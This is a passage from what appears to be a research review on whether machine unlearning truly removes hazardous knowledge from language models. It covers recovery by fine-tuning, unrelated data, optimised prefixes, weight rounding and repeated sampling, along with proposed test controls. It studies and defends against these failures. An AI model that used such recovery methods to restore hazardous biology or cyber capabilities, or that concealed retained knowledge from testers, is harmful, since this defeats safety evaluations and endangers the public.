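The RMU result holds under either correction. For NPO, five examples restored either most of the knowledge or almost none, depending on the choice of floor. Five examples were too few to establish what the model contained, because a larger amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text restored its full score.

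Feng and colleagues describe the five examples as coming from the retain set, but the original paper took them from the forget set, whose examples are more likely to teach the model something relevant. Their conclusion about RMU still holds, since ten retain-set examples brought the score to 61.6%.

### How fast a model would learn with nothing left

Suppose an unlearned model regains a set of facts in 100 steps. If a model that had never seen the facts would need 5,000 steps to learn them, the unlearned model probably still had most of the knowledge. If the model that had never seen them would need 110 steps, the unlearned model had little or no head start. Deeb and Roger call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with using relearning time as a measure.

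Tran and Woo's own argument for measuring speed illustrates the problem. They note that a model trained on relevant data learns a new task faster than one with random weights, even when both start with similar accuracy. But the trained model has never seen the new task, so its speed comes from related knowledge, which a developer who unlearns only hazardous biology would want to keep.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) measures how large this effect can be in image classifiers. The test uses no images. It generates random activations, labels the ones the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains only the last layer. The table shows average accuracy on real images of the forgotten class after this retraining, for three standard sets of photographs.

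| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed to the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Unlearned by fine-tuning on other classes | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 71.6% | 81.9% | 49.6% |

All the never-exposed networks had scored zero before the test, yet they appeared to recover a third or more of a class they had never seen. The retrained layer had probably learned to give the spare label to anything unfamiliar. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the never-exposed network's recovery score, class by class, and treat only the excess as evidence of what earlier training left behind. Networks fine-tuned on other classes showed no excess on average. Networks given random labels showed a clear excess, although on CIFAR-10 they had scored 12.8% before the test rather than zero.

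The same correction works for language models. If a is the unlearned model's accuracy after relearning, o the original model's and n the never-exposed model's, all after the same training, then

corrected recovery = (a − n) / (o − n)

This replaces the 25% floor with a measured one that accounts for guessing, habits such as choosing long answers, and anything the training taught. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested its own unlearning method, DareU, on fictional authors and used a retrained model as a reference. DareU resisted relearning better than rival methods, but not as well as the retrained model.

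### When the test does the teaching

Feng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could itself raise the score of a model that could not have known the answers. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors, ten for each. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly, although it had never seen the facts needed to answer them. In a relearning test, that improvement would have looked like hidden knowledge coming back.

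Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. The way the wrong answers were written might also have given clues. Their argument holds only if the training and held-out questions are about different people, which they say is the case. With ten questions per author, a split by question would have put many authors in both sets.

Prompts can carry information as well. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* used an automatic search to find a prefix of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can hold

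100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The prefix therefore had more than enough room to store everything it appeared to recover. Guessing alone gets 25% of the answers right, and an ideal code could raise accuracy to 55% with fewer than 400 bits.

The prefix had room for the answers, but this does not show that it contained them. The search used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Information about the other answers must have come from either the unlearned model, where it would have been hidden, or the original model, which the search also used. Better guessing may explain part of the gain.

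Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prefix can inject answers into a model. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology test, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix to the original model raised its score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The result is suggestive, but the original model had not unlearned anything, so the prefix may have brought out knowledge the model already had.

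The result depends on the format of the relearning data and on how a researcher reads the answer. With the prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. Fine-tuned models showed a similar gap, especially after NPO. They returned to the original score when judged by letters, but not when judged by the probability of each answer's text.

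Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Minimal information injection means that a test should put as little new information into the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means that a test should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including written answers. They suggest that researchers give attackers a fixed "injection budget" and publish it. Every training-based test injects some information, so the budget is more useful alongside a never-exposed model, which shows how much the injected information contributed.

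### What independent facts rule out

Deeb and Roger's test answers much of this criticism, because if the two groups of facts are truly independent, training the model on one cannot teach it the other, however long the training lasts. A researcher can therefore train on hundreds of examples. If both groups came from overlapping material, the researcher would have to stop early or risk teaching the model the answers.

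They checked this with the model that had never seen the invented birthdays. After the same training, it scored 31.2%, only about 6 points above chance, so the training had taught it little or nothing about the held-out birthdays. In their experiment with deliberately hidden birthdays, relearning raised accuracy to 83%. With 31.2% as the floor and the model's earlier accuracy of 98% as the ceiling, the corrected recovery was 78%, far more than teaching could explain.

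Deeb and Roger could run this check only on the birthdays, because Llama 3 8B had already learned many of the historical dates and answers to WMDP questions in its original training. For those datasets, the claim that the facts are independent depends on how the researchers chose and filtered them. Feng and colleagues' result is a reason to test that claim on a model that was never exposed to the facts, whenever one exists.

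The choice of training facts can also affect the result, even when those facts are independent of the test facts. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divided WMDP questions into groups A, B and C. They made a model unlearn A while keeping B and C, then A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one group after relearning another, with RMU as the unlearning method.

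| Relearned group → tested group | Ordinary RMU, questions | Ordinary RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| A → C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |

A tester who had only group C and trained on multiple-choice questions would have found that the model scored at chance on group A after layered unlearning, and might have declared the knowledge removed. Training on plain text about the same topics raised the score by 10 points. Some of that gain may come from teaching, because Qian and colleagues split WMDP at random and several of its questions draw on the same information, which is why Deeb and Roger had filtered the benchmark.

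### Slowing the training without removing anything

A speed measure can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a number w in a model determines one of its answers, and a developer replaces w with the product c·v, where c is fixed at 0.01 and v starts at 100w. The product still equals w, so the model behaves exactly as before. But if training adjusts only v, the gradient is a hundred times smaller, and each change to v moves the product by only a hundredth as much. At the same learning rate, the model learns 10,000 times more slowly. An attacker can undo this by multiplying the learning rate by 10,000.

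If the developer first unlearned the answer by changing v, a test at the usual learning rate would show almost no recovery. A never-exposed model with ordinary weights would learn the answer far faster, so comparing the two models would also seem to show that the knowledge was gone. TAR, which resisted fine-tuning only at the lowest learning rate, shows the same risk in practice.

Tran and Woo prove, for idealised loss functions, that the delay under gradient descent is at most

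(steepest curvature / gentlest curvature) × (starting loss − lowest loss)

The first factor, the condition number, measures how hard the loss is to minimise. The unlearning method aims to raise both factors by increasing the loss on the forget set and repeatedly mixing random noise into the weights. The noise may well destroy knowledge, but slow relearning does not show that it has, since a badly conditioned model can be slow to train regardless of what knowledge it contains.

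The results also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. With plain gradient descent on image classifiers, Tran and Woo's method produced long delays. For image generators they used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The method was designed to make retraining harder, but adding both parts of it to two existing unlearning techniques made these generators slightly easier to retrain. The delay fell from 538 to 517 for one technique and from 530 to 507 for the other.

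Deeb and Roger distinguish whether information is present in the weights from whether an attacker can easily make the model useful again. Relearning speed is still worth measuring because it directly shows how easily an attacker could do this with the training method and data the tester used.

### Controls for a relearning test

- Give a never-exposed model the same training, and use its score as the floor. If no such model exists, run the same procedure on comparable invented facts to see how much it teaches.
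- Give the original model the same training, and use its score as the ceiling.
- Run the test on a model with deliberately hidden knowledge. If the test cannot bring that knowledge back, its failure on an unlearned model means little.
- Choose training examples that do not help with the test questions, remove duplicates, and state how much data and training the attack used.
- Try several learning rates and more than one optimiser. Publish the whole recovery curve, and record a threshold the model never reached as "not reached within N steps".
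- Train on both questions and ordinary text, and score written answers as well as letters.
- Compare unlearning methods from the same starting accuracy, because a gain of 10 points from 25% is hard to compare with one from 40%. Xiao and colleagues did this for MCU by choosing versions with nearly identical accuracy before the attack, and its advantage remained.
- Test unrelated abilities before and after relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a case in which fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. If scores rise on every subject at once, the gain on hazardous questions may be no more than general repair.

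## Recovery without any hazardous data

A relearning test can teach a model the very answers it was meant to uncover. Researchers can avoid this by training on data that has nothing to do with the answers, as ordinary users do when they adapt a model to their own work. Write D for the data and A for the training procedure. If D is statistically independent of the weights and of the answer Y, the data-processing inequality gives

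I(A(U(θ), D), Y) ≤ I(U(θ), Y)

Training on D may make the answer easier to extract, but the answer must already have been in the unlearned weights. The training can also improve how a model handles multiple-choice questions, so a small gain is weak evidence that the model retained the knowledge.

### Web pages, maths problems and news

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, and then fine-tuned the unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. LLMU makes a model worse at predicting forget-set text while keeping its outputs on other text close to the original's. The table shows WMDP scores before unlearning, after unlearning, and after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

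| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% → 18.5% → 66.2% | 42.0% → 14.3% → 41.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% → 14.6% → 65.7% | 42.0% → 10.6% → 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% → 3.0% → 72.7% | 46.6% → 1.0% → 47.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% → 10.8% → 72.0% | 46.6% → 6.0% → 46.8% |

The middle scores are below 25% because the unlearned models often gave no usable answer. Some of the recovery therefore comes only from the models answering again. Answering again would bring a model with no knowledge to about 25% in biology, or 46% if it always chose the longest answer, but not to 66%. General web pages include some biology, so the data is not strictly independent of the answers. But when Doshi and Stickland made the same models unlearn biology as a whole, 100 training steps usually restored it, and that is very little training for learning a subject.

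Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B to solve school maths problems or to sort news stories by subject. As the models got better at these tasks, their WMDP biology scores rose again. Unlearning with RMU had lowered the scores further than unlearning with NPO, but its effect wore off faster. Wang and colleagues point out that companies often fine-tune a model after unlearning, so a customer who wanted only a maths tutor could restore hazardous knowledge without noticing.

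Very little data can be enough for recovery. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ten retain-set examples brought an RMU model to 61.6%, a model with only refusal training to 57.0%, and an NPO model to 52.7%, so RMU held up worse than refusal training. A thousand examples restored the capability in all three.

The effect also occurs in image models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on retained data alone restored forgotten classes for most unlearning methods in vision models, while a retrained model stayed robust. The retrained model is an important control because it shows that the training itself doesn't supply what was lost. In image generators, training on other concepts brought back an erased one. Language models whose developers had filtered out hazardous text also did not change under unrelated training.

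Wang and colleagues' defence, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

λ ‖∇_w ℓ(w∘θ; D)‖², taken at w = 1

Here ℓ is the loss on an ordinary fine-tuning task, w is a single number that scales the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when slightly changing w would barely change the loss. ILU used only one such task during unlearning and was on average 23% more robust than RMU across six fine-tuning tasks. However, it may leave the knowledge in place, since the penalty encourages the model to change little under fine-tuning but doesn't require it to lose any knowledge.

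### Public text on a related topic

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied an attacker who can fine-tune an unlearned model but has only public text on a related subject. They unlearned Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B on the WMDP forget sets. For 15 WMDP questions, they found public articles on the same subjects, had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them, and checked that these paragraphs did not directly answer any test question.

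The models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer choices, and a language model rated their answers from 1 to 10. After gradient ascent, the average rating was 1.27. Training on the public text raised it to 6.2, close to the level before unlearning. Another experiment applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Three unlearning methods lowered its ratings from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, and the ratings then rose again to between 5.08 and 5.2.

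These ratings are weaker evidence than multiple-choice scores. The unlearned models often produced broken text, and a judge may give a fluent answer a high rating even if it is wrong, so some of the increase could come from repaired fluency.

Their tests with specific names avoid this problem. They made a Llama 2 model forget Harry Potter, then trained it on passages stripped of every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model again gave "Hermione Granger" as the answer to a question about her. In this test and a similar one on book titles from TOFU, the attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning.

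In an artificial example, recovery depended on how strongly the model had learned an association. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often "Anthony Mark" came back.

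| Steps of training | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The original model had memorised the lists exactly, including pairs that appeared only once. Unlearning may have removed those rare pairs, or 17 steps may have been too few to bring them out. For either reason, this kind of test could fail to recover a hazardous fact that appears only once or twice in the training data.

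### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is more closely related to what the model lost. Several of them later built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts training texts into three levels of relevance, and found that the most relevant texts restored the most knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute much of this to the experimental design. BLUR's sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps, and recovery sometimes peaked before training ended. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

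They then separated topic from sentence structure. A Llama 2 model that had learned all 200 of TOFU's invented authors had to forget ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences s₁ and s₂ are, they used

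similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn s₁ into s₂) / (length of the longer sentence)

The questions about different authors scored 0.45 for similarity to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. They also restored more of the missing names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while the questions about different authors, which had the same form as the test questions, brought the names back within a few steps. Only the questions about the same authors contained the missing names, so the questions about different authors could not have taught the model those names.

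Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the template much more than on the name, because the template appears in many forget-set answers. Training on other authors restores the model's ability to produce the template, and the model can then produce the name as well.

The proposed remedy is to have a language model paraphrase the forget-set questions into varied forms before unlearning. This reduced the similarity between the forget set and the same-form training questions from 0.45 to 0.22, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which did less damage. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without paraphrasing.

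The evidence is strongest for facts taught by fine-tuning in rigid sentences, as in TOFU. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning methods could remove recently taught birthdays but fail on knowledge from original training, so paraphrasing may do less for hazardous biology. On WMDP, BLUR's three sets also differ little in sentence similarity (0.22, 0.21 and 0.18), so sentence structure can explain less there. Topic may still matter. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of how text on the same topic could revive lost knowledge, although it covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning.

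Whichever explanation is right, the names were still in the weights. The difference matters more to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company could reject training data about a forbidden topic, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless sentences in the right form would be much harder to catch.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a finished model's weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory, which is called quantization. A common method rounds each weight w in a group to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

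Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group, ignoring sign) / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. The step is then 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0309, rounding has the following effect:

| | Before rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0312 | 0.03125 | 0.03 |
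| Unlearned model | 0.0309 | 0.030625 | 0.03 |

At 8 bits the two models still differ, but at 4 bits the change is gone. If this happened to every weight, the rounded unlearned model would be identical to the rounded original. But *QUAIL* (2026) notes that a small change makes the same rounded value likely but not certain. For example, a weight that went from 0.0351 to 0.0348 would round to 0.03 instead of 0.04. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.0003 crosses one 3% of the time.

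In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning in practice. They trained models on news articles or Harry Potter novels, made them forget part of the material, and then rounded the weights. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the novels' text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each method's name gives the forget loss first and then how the method protected other knowledge, either by training on the retain set or by keeping outputs on that set close to the original model's.

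| Model | Before rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, close outputs | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, close outputs | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. Across methods that protected other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the material before rounding and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding hardly changed the scores of the model trained without the novels, so it does not raise scores by itself. With that model as the floor and the rounded original as the ceiling, corrected recovery at 4 bits was 73% to 86% for three of the methods in the table, but only 6% for gradient ascent with retain training.

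This is unusually clean evidence that knowledge was hidden. Rounding to the nearest step uses no training data or special prompts, so it cannot add the text of a novel to a model. Two other rounding methods, which are more elaborate and use samples of general text, gave similar results on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues blame the way developers protect a model's other abilities during unlearning. Developers use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with about 0.0003 in ordinary training, and penalise changes on the retain set, so the weights barely move. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the updated weights in a small Llama model had moved by at least half a 4-bit step after two standard unlearning methods.

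### Smaller effects on WMDP, and defences

The 83% figure doesn't hold on every benchmark. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) estimate that unlearning moves a typical weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001, while a 4-bit step is about 0.00084. Yet after rounding, WMDP biology scores rose by at most 5 to 7 percentage points. Other unlearning methods they tested survived rounding mainly because they had removed almost no knowledge, lowering scores by an average of 1.6 points.

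If rounding cancelled nearly all of the change, the scores should have returned almost to their original level. They did not, possibly because the few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a full step. In the earlier example, 3% of the weights would move by 0.01, an average of 0.0003 across all weights, which equals the original change. Rounding would then concentrate the change in fewer weights and add noise, without fully cancelling it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a different explanation, in which forgetting depends on a few directions so sensitive that rounding noise is enough to disturb it.

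Most defences make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' own method, SURE, uses a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With SURE, the last method in the table scored 17.6 before rounding and 16.1 after. But adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain training cut the model's score on a test of factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero. Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, changes about 3% of the weights and enlarges any change smaller than a 4-bit step. Rounding then lowered the WMDP biology score by another 4 points.

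Two other methods from 2026 also resist recovery fairly well. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on either MUSE or WMDP. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low scores on MUSE at 4 bits, although one of its four measures rose by 9 points, which still left it below a retrained model's score.

An unlearned change can survive rounding even if the knowledge is still in the model. MANSU's last step, for example, would make a change survive whether it had destroyed a fact or only blocked access to it. A defence against rounding may also leave a model vulnerable to fine-tuning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that unlearning held up much better at 4 bits when it was done through LoRA and the added weights were merged into the model before rounding. But Hu and colleagues found that models unlearned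 through LoRA were especially easy to restore with public text.

### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling changes nothing in the model. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one answer per question. Ordinary chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the forgotten answer each time, greedy decoding may never show it, but the chance that it appears at least once in 128 attempts is

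1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this as the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. They drew 200 answers to each question. When every answer either reveals the fact or does not, and c of n answers reveal it, their estimate for one question is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The table shows results for a small Llama model on TOFU, with a separate model judging whether an answer implied the correct one. RULE is their own method, which repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set.

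| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never exposed to the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Repeated sampling raised NPO's score from 20.6% to 74.5%, but the never-exposed model reached 62.2% by guessing. On a scale where the never-exposed model is 0% and the original model is 100%, NPO's corrected recovery was 31% with one answer and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling did reveal more, but the raw scores greatly overstate how much. Guessing distorts multiple-choice tests even more, because picking at random among four options gives a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries.

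RULE has the opposite problem. If a model gives the right answer far less often than a model that never knew it, the first model may have learned to avoid that answer, which requires some trace of it.

If a model gives a forgotten answer after its weights are rounded or it is trained on unrelated data, this shows that the change restored access to something in its weights. Sampling doesn't change the model, so recovering an answer that way shows only that the first test was weak, because the model could already give the answer when the developer declared it forgotten.

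### Certifying a model that will change

Suppose a developer tests an unlearned model at 16 bits, certifies that the knowledge is gone and then releases a 4-bit version. The developer has certified a model that nobody outside the company will use. If the 4-bit version reproduces the forgotten material far more often than a never-exposed model rounded in the same way, then the 16-bit model still had the knowledge, because rounding added none. A low score at 4 bits would not prove that the knowledge was gone from the 16-bit model.

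The developer can test every format it plans to release and sample many answers from each. It can also fine-tune the model on a few everyday tasks, including some with sentences in the same form as the test questions, and do the same with a never-exposed model if one exists. But it cannot test every later adaptation. A certificate based on test scores should therefore name the exact weights, precision and sampling settings, and should not extend to fine-tuned versions. The developer can repeat the tests after each customer's fine-tuning if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

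## Why hidden knowledge returns quickly

Researchers saw small neural networks recover forgotten items long before anyone tried to make a language model unlearn something. The mathematics of the simplest case shows why training on some items can restore others, and why the simplest version of this explanation doesn't fully explain recovery in language models.

### Spontaneous recovery in small networks

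In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski taught a small network to connect written words with their meanings. After they damaged its connections and retrained it on most of the words, its performance on the remaining words also improved. *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* repeats the experiment with a simpler kind of network, which learned 20 words perfectly. Setting half its weights to zero lowered accuracy on two of the words to 80.5% on average, and retraining on the other 18 raised it to 82.5%. About half of the 30 runs showed no recovery, and retraining for four times as long turned the average gain into a loss of 5 points. The effect also disappeared when the words' meanings had no features in common.

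Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that unrelated training can help a network recover what it has forgotten. They taught a network 100 pairs of patterns, made it partly forget them, and then trained it on five new pairs. They repeated the last two stages 380 times. When random noise in the weights had caused the forgetting, performance on the original pairs improved in 65% of runs after one pass through the new data, and more than half of the runs still showed an improvement after 50 passes. When training on other pairs had caused the forgetting, 63% of runs improved at first, but the share fell below half after the fifth pass.

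Their explanation is geometric. Let A be the original weights, B the weights after forgetting, and C weights that solve the new task. Moving from B towards C at first brings the network closer to A if

(C − B)·(A − B) = r² + (C − A)·(A − B) > 0

where r is the distance from A to B. If the forgetting was random, the last term is as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size is rd/√n, where d is the distance from A to C and n is the number of weights. With thousands of weights this is usually much smaller than r², so almost any new task should help at first. The real effect was weaker. Harvey and Stone blame their simplifying assumptions, such as training that moves in a straight line.

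### The linear case

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove a stronger result for networks whose output is w·x, where x is the input and w the weights. Suppose the weights w₀ give the right answer to every item in two sets. Forgetting then adds a random vector v, equally likely to point in any direction. If the rows of X₁ are the inputs of set 1, the total squared error on that set is now

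E_before = ‖X₁v‖²

The network relearns only set 2. In a linear network, the gradient of an item's error is a multiple of its input, so training can change the weights only in directions that the inputs of set 2 span. It removes all of v that lies in those directions, because anything left there would cause an error on set 2, and it leaves the rest of v alone. If P₂ is the projection onto those directions, then

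w₂ = w₀ + (I − P₂)v

E_after = ‖X₁(I − P₂)v‖²

Let σ² be the average square of each entry of v. Averaged over all directions of v, the error on set 1 falls by

σ²‖X₁P₂‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. This can't be negative, so on average relearning set 2 never makes set 1 worse. It is zero only if every input in set 1 is orthogonal to every input in set 2.

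For an example with two weights, let set 1 be the single input a₁ = (1, 0) and set 2 the single input a₂ = (1, 1)/√2, which is at 45 degrees to it. Relearning a₂ turns v = (v₁, v₂) into

v − (v·a₂)a₂ = ((v₁ − v₂)/2, (v₂ − v₁)/2)

The squared error on a₁ was v₁², which averages σ². It is now (v₁ − v₂)²/4, which averages σ²/2, half as much. Four values of v show how much the result can vary.

| v | Error on a₁ before | Error on a₁ after |
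|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, forgetting had not affected a₁, and relearning a₂ introduced an error. In this example, about 65% of directions lead to an improvement. Stone and Jupp give a figure of 68% for two-weight networks in general, and prove that it approaches 100% as networks grow, provided both sets grow in proportion.

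Relearning set 2 helps recover set 1 because both sets use the same weights, even if their answers are completely unrelated. This differs from generalisation, in which a network works out some answers from others. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) made the same distinction for networks with a hidden layer, and found that recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their original values. Stone and Jupp also prove that learning a new set of items helps set 1 less, on average, than relearning set 2.

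However, if the inputs point in random directions, the effect shrinks as the network grows, because relearning n₂ items removes a fraction n₂/n of the error on the others. Relearning 90 items removes 90% of the error in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000. In a model with 7 billion weights, five examples would remove practically nothing, yet five examples restored most of an RMU model's biology score. So unlearning a language model can't be much like adding random noise to a linear network with random inputs. The damage must lie mostly in directions that a few examples can correct. If v lies entirely within the span of set 2, then P₂v = v, and relearning set 2 removes all of v.

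### When weights decay instead

The result also depends on how the network forgot. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008), the weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting at random, so that w₁ = rw₀ with r below 1. Relearning set 2 then worsens performance on set 1 on average.

Take the same two inputs. Let the right answer for a₂ be 1 and the right answer for a₁ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose all the weights halve. Every output halves too, so the squared error on a₁ is 0.25 in either case. Relearning a₂ adds 0.5a₂ to the weights, which raises the output for a₁ by about 0.35. If the right answer for a₁ is 1, the output becomes 0.85 and the error falls to 0.02. If it is −1, the output becomes −0.15 and the error rises to 0.73. The average error goes up from 0.25 to 0.375. In general, the average increase is

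(1 − r)²‖X₁P₂w₀‖²

After random drift, the weights contain errors that relearning can cancel. After decay, the weights are just too small, and relearning set 2 enlarges them only in directions that fit set 2. This result assumes that the answers in set 1 are equally likely to be positive or negative. If the two sets have similar answers, as when both are 1 in the example, relearning set 2 can still help recover set 1.

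Setting half the weights to zero, as in the repeat of Hinton and Sejnowski's experiment, combines the two kinds of forgetting, because it halves each weight on average and adds random variation around that average. This may be one reason the recovery was so weak, although that network was not linear and its zeroed weights stayed at zero.

Unlearning moves the weights in a direction determined by the developer's loss function, so it is neither random drift nor uniform decay. Three accounts of what unlearning changes are based on networks of very different sizes.

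### A wrapper around an intact capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely alters a capability, and that the model instead learns a small transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper. They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In much of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one.

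After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model did badly at counting a's, but linear probes could still read the number of a's from its activations in most settings. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. Briefly retraining it on the original data also restored the ability, within 100 to 1,000 steps when the model had often counted b's in its original training.

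Jain and colleagues also tested models that write children's stories. They took models that could write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they used a model that had never trained on stories with twists. Some of the fine-tuned models still wrote many twists, which makes their quick recovery less surprising. But in two of them, the share of stories with a twist had fallen to 12%, the same as in the control. Thirty training steps raised it to 44% and 56%, compared with 31% in the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

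The letter-counting result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers built in a shortcut that made a wrapper the easiest solution. Their fine-tuning also taught a new task rather than suppressing an old one. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) studied actual unlearning, comparing a language model's activations on the same inputs before and after. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. That fits a wrapper near the output, but the unlearning method RMU distorts activations much earlier, so the pattern doesn't hold for every method.

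### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues locate the change caused by unlearning in particular directions of the activations rather than in particular neurons. Their method, MCU, is based on the finding that unlearning mainly shifts the dominant components of the activations, which carry patterns shared by many texts. It shifts the minor components, which carry details of individual texts, less. This held for different unlearning losses.

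To measure how much of the shift relearning undoes, they calculate for each component direction p_k

recovery = (h_unlearned − h_relearned)·p_k / (h_unlearned − h_original)·p_k

where h stands for the activations at each stage. A value of 1 means that relearning has completely reversed the shift. In a simplified model of training, recovery after t steps is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ_k²t)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along p_k and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the shift along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

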